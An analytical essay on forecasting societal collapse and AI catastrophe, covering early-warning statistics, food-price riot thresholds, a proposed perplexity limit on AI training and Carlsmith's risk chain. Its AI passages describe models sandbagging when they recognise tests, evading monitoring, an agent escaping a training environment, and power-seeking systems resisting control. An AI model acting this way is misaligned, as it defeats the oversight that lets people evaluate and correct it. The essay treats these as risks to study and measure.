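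*The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović, 2026), an essay with Nils Gilman, presents AI as a threat to meritocracy. In *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) argue that for forty years the same people have held the best jobs and received much of the income from capital, and that this is now ending. If so, the elite could split into owners who gain from AI and professionals who lose their earnings, the kind of division that structural-demographic theory treats as dangerous. Tax records could show whether this is happening, because fewer people would be both top earners and top investors.

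In 1941, James Burnham argued that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. Capitalists have prospered since then, which is a reason to be cautious about confident forecasts of which elite AI will ruin.

### Which loops have measured strengths

| Loop or link | Source | Evidence for its strength |
|---|---|---|
| More people have more children | HANDY, World3 | Measured from birth and death records |
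| More investment builds more capital | World3 | Measured from national accounts |
| Depletion makes extraction costlier | World3 | Partly measured, for example in the falling energy return on oil |
| Pollution harms health and crops | World3 | Harm is measurable; the delay could be 20 years or 116 |
| Elite consumption starves workers | HANDY | Assumed |
| Added complexity brings falling returns | Tainter | Measured in patents and drug research |
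| Falling returns lead to collapse | Tainter | Only drawn |
| AI takes over professional work | Turchin | Estimated as a share of tasks, not of jobs |
| Displaced professionals organize revolts | Turchin | Historical examples, no measured rate |
| Less need for workers weakens human influence | Kulveit and colleagues | Only drawn |

Modelers have mostly measured the feedback loops that produce growth and assumed the ones that would turn growth into collapse. This is partly unavoidable, since a growing society provides very little data on collapse. But researchers could already start to measure the link between lost careers and political action. AI will affect some professions years before others, so they could follow graduates in professions affected early and late, and compare how many join protest movements, run for office or give up on politics.

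## Warning signs before a sudden change

Simulations such as World3 depend on equations for a decline that nobody has observed. Some ecologists look for a warning that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They argue that many kinds of system recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, where a slight push causes a large and sudden change. They call this critical slowing down and have looked for it in lakes, fisheries, the climate and, more recently, past societies.

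One equation shows why it might happen:

dx/dt = m − x² + random shocks

Here x is the state of the system, such as public confidence in a government, and m is a slowly changing condition that supports it, such as the food supply. While m is positive, x settles at √m and returns there after a small shock, but if a shock pushes x below −√m, x keeps falling. As m shrinks, these two points move closer to each other, and they meet at m = 0. When m is negative, x has nowhere to settle and collapses even without a shock.

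We can find the speed of recovery by writing x as √m + y, where y is a small deviation. Ignoring the y² term gives dy/dt = −2√m × y, so the recovery rate, 2√m, falls to zero as m approaches zero. The table compares a system far from the tipping point with one close to it. Time is in years, and the size of the random shocks, σ, is 0.1.

| | m = 1 | m = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, 2√m | 2 | 0.4 |
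| Time to recover from half of a shock | 4 months | 21 months |
| Correlation between one year and the next, e^(−2√m) | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Variance, σ²/(4√m) | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Distance from resting point to point of no return, 2√m | 2 | 0.4 |

When a system recovers slowly from shocks, each year's value still reflects much of the previous year's shock, so autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own recent past) rises. Variance also rises, because new shocks add to earlier ones that the system has not yet absorbed.

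Variance is a less reliable signal than autocorrelation because it also rises when the shocks get bigger. Doubling the size of the shocks, σ, quadruples the variance and leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Neither signal can be used to predict the date of a collapse, and neither helps if a single enormous shock causes a healthy system to collapse.

### Two archaeological tests

Sean Downey and colleagues looked for rising autocorrelation and variance in the population of Neolithic Europe, which grew quickly after farming arrived and later crashed. Because no census exists, they used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a stand-in for population. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* supports this method, since the number of dates rises and falls with the share of young people in cemeteries, a separate sign of population growth. Both autocorrelation and variance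 rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions.

Downey and colleagues also looked for signals first and then predicted which communities would collapse. According to *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), they found the signals remarkably accurate. But all nine regions eventually collapsed, so no signal could be a false alarm.

The timing of the warning signals was also imprecise. IFLScience reports that the population of the Paris Basin crashed 6,225 years ago, after signals about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The first signal came nearly 600 years before the crash and the second about 75 years before, a gap not much larger than the error in many radiocarbon dates.

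*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses much better data. Archaeologists have spent a century collecting building timber in the US Southwest. Where a beam's outermost ring survives, it gives the year the tree was cut down, so the timber provides a yearly record of construction over eight centuries. Scheffer and colleagues treat this record as an indirect sign of social attitudes, reasoning that insecurity and unrest would disrupt normal building.

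Scheffer and colleagues examined five transformations, in which people abandoned old settlements, architecture and pottery styles. Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of them. The researchers generated 1,000 random series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations as the real one, and estimated the probability of getting such a result by chance at 0.0038. Drought alone doesn't explain the pattern. Every period included poor conditions for maize that didn't end it, and the first two periods ended during dips in growing conditions that were milder than some that people had already survived.

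The exception was the most dramatic of the five, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region in the late 13th century. The signals beforehand were erratic. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the series may be too short and noisy, or that this departure, which came during a severe climatic downturn, was a different kind of event. Either way, a forecaster relying on autocorrelation would have had no clear warning.

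One of the four successes, a sharp drop in building in 1217, also depends on a choice made after seeing the data. The drop falls within one of the conventional archaeological periods rather than at its end. Counting it is defensible, but the test would have been stronger if Scheffer and colleagues had fixed the list of transformations before looking at construction. Some of the transformations may also not have been collapses, since people can change how they live without their society losing complexity or population.

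### Looking only at the cases that collapsed

Both studies began with societies that had already changed abruptly. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) had earlier shown that choosing cases this way can produce false warning signals. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held every parameter constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 runs still collapsed by chance.

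Boettiger and Hastings then examined the data just before each of these collapses, as a historian would, and in many cases found the warning signals of rising variance and autocorrelation. A healthy population reaches the danger zone by chance only if it takes many downward steps in quick succession. During such a run, each value is close to the one before, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises variance.

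The fallacy in their title comes from a Californian court case. An expert witness testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a suspect's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Any one innocent person is very unlikely to match, but a few people among millions may, and the match doesn't show which of them is guilty. Similarly, collapses rarely happen by chance, but a researcher who searches history for collapses will find the few that did.

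Looking for signals only before collapses also leaves out the calm periods needed to estimate the false alarm rate. Suppose that 5% of centuries end in collapse and that signals precede seven of every nine collapses, as in Neolithic Europe. If signals also appear in 5% of calm centuries, a society that shows them has a 45% chance of collapse. If they appear in half of calm centuries, the chance is 8%, barely above the base rate. The Neolithic results are consistent with either false alarm rate.

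Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which are possible with laboratory populations and even whole lakes. They also fitted an equation for an approaching tipping point to the 266 collapses and got no false alarms, though they warn that this method isn't immune to the problem. Historians can't repeat the events of the 13th century, but they could compute autocorrelation for every stretch of the Pueblo record, including those that ended without a sudden change, and count how often it rose as steeply.

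*Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the years before Ukraine's 2014 crisis, the correlation among 19 common public fears rose by about 64% and their variance by 29%. The same caution applies to this example, which covers only one country before one crisis. Gorban and colleagues also find that in living things under stress, correlations between traits rise at first but fall again close to death. If societies behave that way too, an analyst could take either a rise or a fall as a warning.

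### A food price threshold for riots

A simpler approach is to watch the slow variable itself and issue a warning when it crosses a threshold. Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, compared the dates of food riots with the United Nations' index of world food prices. The riots clustered around two price peaks, one in 2008, when there were more than 60 riots in 30 countries, and one that coincided with the Arab uprisings of early 2011. Lagi and colleagues concluded that riots become likely when the index is above 210.

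On 13 December 2010, Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam sent the US government a report that identified a risk of unrest and political instability from food prices. The self-immolation in Tunisia that set off the uprisings happened four days later. They deserve credit for the timing, but they don't claim that the report named a threshold, a country or a date. "The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East", their paper that gives a threshold of 210 on the FAO Food Price Index, is dated July 2011, after the governments of Tunisia and Egypt had fallen.

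Lagi and colleagues put the probability that the link between riots and prices above 210 is due to chance at less than one in ten million. This greatly overstates the evidence, because they tested the threshold on the same riots they had used to choose it. The riots of 2008 were also hardly independent, since a single surge in prices lay behind most of them. When Lagi and colleagues counted the Arab uprisings as one event, the probability that it coincided with high prices by chance was just under 6%. They also attributed three riots at lower prices to local conditions, such as floods in India, and treated two more as early effects of rising prices.

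Lagi and colleagues also fitted a curve to the underlying rise in prices and projected that it would cross the threshold in July 2012, or in 2013 after correcting for inflation. They expected persistent and spreading unrest to follow. Prices stayed near the threshold in 2012 and 2013, and *South African Riots* (2013), a follow-up to their work, linked unrest in South Africa to the food crisis and a drought in the United States. Prices then fell, and from 2015 to 2020 the index averaged about a fifth below the threshold.

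Unrest rose again in 2019, although the food price index was still low. Mass protests brought down the presidents of Sudan and Algeria and spread through Iraq and Lebanon, in the same region as the 2011 uprisings. The Sudanese protests began over the price of bread, which had risen because the government cut subsidies. In 2022 the index reached a record high. Sri Lanka's president fled that year amid shortages, but the Arab countries saw no unrest on the scale of 2011.

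The food-price threshold missed one wave of uprisings and came close to a false alarm for another. Food may still matter a great deal, but local food prices relative to income are probably a better variable than a world index. Researchers could test this by counting unrest in poor food-importing countries in years when food is cheap as well as years when it is expensive.

### A threshold for AI

Critical slowing down is measured by how long a system takes to return to its resting level after a shock. AI progress has no such level, so critical slowing down has no direct counterpart in a capability trend. A threshold in a slowly changing variable is a closer fit, provided researchers can measure that variable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity.

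Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, which is called pretraining. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

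Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he adds, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be".

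Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

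Perplexity would have given little warning of the last big change in AI, when reasoning models arrived and capability trends steepened. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that, across the 13 models for which OpenAI published figures, log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart, on either side of that change.

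Since February 2026, log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. This could be the kind of early signal Pachocki wants, since it reflects a change in pretraining that a mixed capability score might obscure. It could also be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured it on a small set of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this produced the faster decline, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

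Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

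Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. They could train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. Governments can also act on food prices, as some did in 2011 after seeing the riots of 2008, but this changes more than the measure because cheaper bread leaves people less hungry.

Developers' scores could mislead even without cheating. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so only the second is below a limit of 0.68. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning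 that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Scoring all models per character on the same hidden text would fix this fairly easily, but deliberate gaming is much harder to prevent.

Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Capabilities might then jump when the limit was lifted, so the limit could make a change more sudden.

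Kaplan is right that loss can't be the only measure, but Pachocki also asked for others, so they disagree less than it first appears. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but a model can distort them more easily. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, and a model that knows it is being tested can deliberately underperform. A raw model's loss on hidden text is harder for the model to fake, so both kinds of measure are worth keeping.

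Critical slowing down may have a better counterpart in human oversight than in AI capability. When a monitoring system fails, staff have to notice the failure, understand it and repair the safeguard. In September, according to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. An outside auditor could record how long each recovery takes. If recoveries took longer over time and new failures began before staff had dealt with the old ones, they would be falling behind, even if no single failure was serious. Companies could hide incidents, so the auditor would need access to internal records.

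A limit also has to be set at a specific level. Lagi and colleagues had two price peaks to base theirs on, and it still did badly. AI developers have no past catastrophe to base one on. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Before it trains its next models, OpenAI could start to close that gap by publishing a list of the capabilities it expects and the loss at which it expects each to appear.

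## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe and what they rest on

AI forecasters have no past catastrophe from which to take a threshold, so some of them split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate how likely people were to lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070. Other forecasters have since reviewed and re-estimated those steps.

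The systems Carlsmith worries about outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would affect those plans. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so such a system with a flawed goal would have a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who got in its way. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

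Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The last two columns are illustrative and shift Carlsmith's first five figures by 12 percentage points and the sixth by four or five.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 68% | 92% |
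| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.3%** | **14.6%** |

Few people could justify an estimate for any of these steps to within 12 percentage points, yet the two illustrative results differ by a factor of eleven. When Carlsmith used low and high values for each step, his total ranged even more widely, from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps.

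It is also much easier to argue in 2026 than it was in 2021 that the first two steps have already happened. If they have, his other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%.

Errors compound in the same way in the PSI product. Turchin had to assume that PSI's factors should be multiplied, whereas multiplying conditional probabilities is correct by the rules of probability. But if a researcher always measures a PSI factor 20% too high, the error cancels out when they compare one year with another. Such an error doesn't cancel in Carlsmith's chain, because the result is the probability itself.

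### Missing routes and linked steps

A chain of steps covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He would add a percentage point or two for this. He also leaves out other kinds of disaster, such as people using AI to seize power. If five independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%.

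*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report's chain of conditions describes how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when it could describe how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, safety is the outcome that requires several things to happen. If lasting safety requires six achievements, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of getting all six is about 26%. A long chain of conditions tends to make its conclusion look unlikely, whether that conclusion is catastrophe or safety.

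Carlsmith reworded his argument in terms of things going well, but he used the same numbers subtracted from 100%, so the result had to be about a 95% chance of safety. He also tried a version with three steps instead of six (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about a 5% risk. He already knew the six-step answer when he did this, and he doesn't claim that it removes much of the bias.

Treating linked steps as independent is a separate mistake, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 12.5%. The correct figure is 36.5%, because the steps tend to happen together.

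Suppose an early disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and people would fail to contain a later one 40% of the time on average. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of both, but the correct figure is 5% if the early disaster scares governments into acting and they then fail only 10% of the time.

Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so in principle he avoids this mistake, but it's hard to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and judge the fifth as someone living there would. Some critics take this as a reason to estimate the final outcome directly. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it depends on, which would make the estimate too high. He seems right that the steps are worth writing out, if only because they show where people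 disagree.

### Where the sceptics leave the chain

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, about Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith reports their median answers as of May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each running product below multiplies the answers for that step and all earlier ones.

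| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Halfway down the chain, the superforecasters' probability is twice Carlsmith's. They disagree with him about what happens once dangerous systems are in use, and most of all about whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks the last step, how bad a future run by AI systems would be, is largely an ethical question. Anyone who counts permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can drop that step and compare Carlsmith's 5.4% with the superforecasters'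 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole outcome directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Estimating in steps may bias people downwards, but a gap of about this size could appear without any bias, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people judge two steps. The first says 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. Their own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

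How people respond to warnings could determine whether the later steps happen. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments would have strong reason to prevent a repeat. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller warnings before that point, which is one reason he doesn't give the trillion-dollar step a higher probability.

He gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. A developer who penalizes a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. More capable systems can better predict what people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. Some companies would also continue despite the warnings, much as emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. OpenAI's pause after an agent escaped in September 2026 is some evidence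 that warnings can work, but a pause at one company is far from enough to solve the problem.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' answers, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much, he thought their record was less proven on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower figures. He concedes that he would have raised his estimate if theirs had been higher, so he has to lower it at least a little because theirs weren't.

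### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether arguing would bring such people's views closer together. Williams, in a write-up for the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part. Hadshar, who wrote up another part of the results, describes four stages of deliberation with incentives for accurate predictions. Participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

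According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For AI alone, the median AI specialist gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The specialists' estimates were about six times as high for AI catastrophe and eight times as high for AI extinction.

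Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the later collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters had the same result. Missing information probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since each side could have supplied what the other lacked. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than whether it is true.

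Both groups also have a likely bias. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, where it is usually safe to predict that nothing dramatic will happen, and that habit would mislead them if AI is an exception. The tournament's short-range questions can show who predicts AI progress better, but accurately forecasting next year's test scores is only weak evidence of being right about extinction by 2100.

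### Surveys and statements from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe of the same size caused by AI. The institute asked about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

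| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single estimate of AI risk hides this fivefold difference, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may partly be disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. By late 2026, the slow-progress scenario was already hard to believe.

The panel's experts and superforecasters largely agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. This fits Carlsmith's chain, where superforecasters expected plenty of trouble but doubted that it would spread worldwide. Some panel members likewise expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

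Experts also had trouble deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of a pandemic that someone designed with a chatbot's help will still give different AI estimates if one blames AI and the other blames the designer.

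Estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a close variant of the question from the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had improved greatly since the survey, so nobody can say how much of the gap reflects new evidence.

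Other surveys measure what researchers want rather than what they expect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

Several well-known researchers publicly estimated the risk of AI catastrophe in the autumn of 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a BBC report that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) notes that he spoke up after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. The Jerusalem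 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". In October, Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put the risk at one in three within ten years, adding that it depends on what people do next (EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026).

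These estimates are far above the panel's. Its median expert gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance that everyone would die, over a period less than half as long.

In September, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no figure (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A reader could take "meaningful" as 3% or 30%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) had listed his probability of doom as 46%, in a table that runs from Yann LeCun's less than 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. The review warns that people on such lists define doom differently, some as extinction and others as permanent disempowerment.

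These estimates are all judgements rather than measurements, but they deserve some weight because the people making them know the systems well. Still, four alarming statements in two months are not independent evidence, because the researchers read one another and react to the same events. Newspapers are also unlikely to run a headline about someone whose estimate is 0.5%. Carlsmith similarly admits that the people he discusses AI risk with most are his friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom are in that circle because they worry about it.

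### Which past cases to count

A forecaster could avoid some of this by starting from a base rate and adjusting it, but a base rate requires a reference class, and AI catastrophe has no obvious one.

Past collapses are one possible basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. For his book *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed 300 states from the past five thousand years and how long each lasted. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* reports Kemp's finding that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then stays high. Kemp made the list partly because earlier writers had relied on a few striking cases, often on islands or in other unusual places. One such case is Easter Island, and later researchers have rejected Jared Diamond's account of it.

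Other forecasters might count new technologies, or species, or nothing at all. When there are few cases, a common method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in k of n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The table applies rough, illustrative counts to the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. The rows for technologies and human species have no time limit.

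| Reference class | Rough count | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| States | One ending per 300 years of a state's life | 22% |
| Worldwide collapses | None in 5,000 years | 1.5% |
| Major new technologies that killed a tenth of humanity | None of 20 | 4.5% |
| Mammal species | One extinction per million years of a species' life | 0.007% |
| Other human species alive alongside ours | Four of four died out | 83% |
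| None | No cases | 50% |

The highest figure is more than ten thousand times the lowest, a spread almost as wide as the one between Yampolskiy and LeCun. Forecasters can also count the members of a class differently, and one who lists 200 technologies instead of 20 gets 0.5%. The 50% in the last row is only what the rule gives when someone knows nothing. It would give 50% for extinction and also 50% for any milder disaster, and those can't both be right.

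Choosing a reference class also means assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether AI is a tool or a rival. A forecaster who counts past technologies assumes that AI is a tool whose failures are accidents. Carlsmith's main argument is that power-seeking systems would work against the people trying to contain them, which dams and reactors don't do. A forecaster who counts human species assumes that AI is a rival, and scientists still disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to the extinction of the other species.

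Some writers prefer the comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on people because people are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people have considerable control over how they build AI. And chimpanzees still exist, so they are an example of lost control, not extinction.

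The argument for using past collapses is that an AI catastrophe would have to overcome governments, armies and markets, and history is the only record of how those fail. This applies most clearly to accounts in which AI gradually weakens institutions. A base rate also keeps forecasters from relying too heavily on imagined scenarios. Carlsmith has a nagging sense that his own scenario is "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of this type are usually wrong.

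However, the 22% in the table is the chance that one state ends for any reason, including conquest or a change of dynasty. Most people usually survived, and neighbouring states carried on. Kemp's ageing pattern is also hard to apply today. The United States turned 250 in 2026, which puts it in the high-risk group, but the People's Republic of China is 77, and nobody can say how old the world economy is. The most important difference is that an AI could plan, unlike a famine or a civil war. The closest matches in Kemp's list are probably the states that fell to better-armed invaders, because they faced an intelligent opponent. A modeller who kept only those states would have a much smaller sample and would have to justify the selection.

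Historical collapses therefore seem a poor basis for estimating the overall probability of AI catastrophe. They are more useful for estimating one component of it, the probability that a society falls apart rather than recovers after an enormous shock. Even for that they are only a rough guide, because the outcomes of past crises have varied so widely.

The collapse models had many faults, but their builders had recorded cases to count, and later researchers could check the models against new cases. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight on the probability that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would end in permanent disempowerment, and neither estimate can be checked because no such disaster has occurred.

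## Scoring AI forecasts before any catastrophe has happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how a trillion-dollar AI disaster would end, but catastrophe models also include forecasts about the years before one, and the dates for some of these have already passed. The table lists five parts of a catastrophe model that researchers can test before a disaster happens.

| Part of the model | Example of a question | Source of the answer |
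|---|---|---|
| Capability dates | When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five? | METR's tests |
| Spending and adoption | How much will the leading AI companies earn? | Company accounts |
| Behaviour of deployed systems | Will a chatbot threaten users who did nothing to provoke it? | Transcripts and audits |
| Incident rates | How much money will people lose to cybercrime? | Police and insurance records |
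| Responses | Will a major government block the release of an AI model? | Published orders |

Researchers can also test a model's inputs before the forecast date arrives. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model forecast the arrival of powerful AI from the growth of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a later check found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth of "effective compute", which combines spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and better algorithms.

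### The tournament's first answers

The 2022 tournament on existential risk had 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
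|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four of these results. Counted as one observation, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

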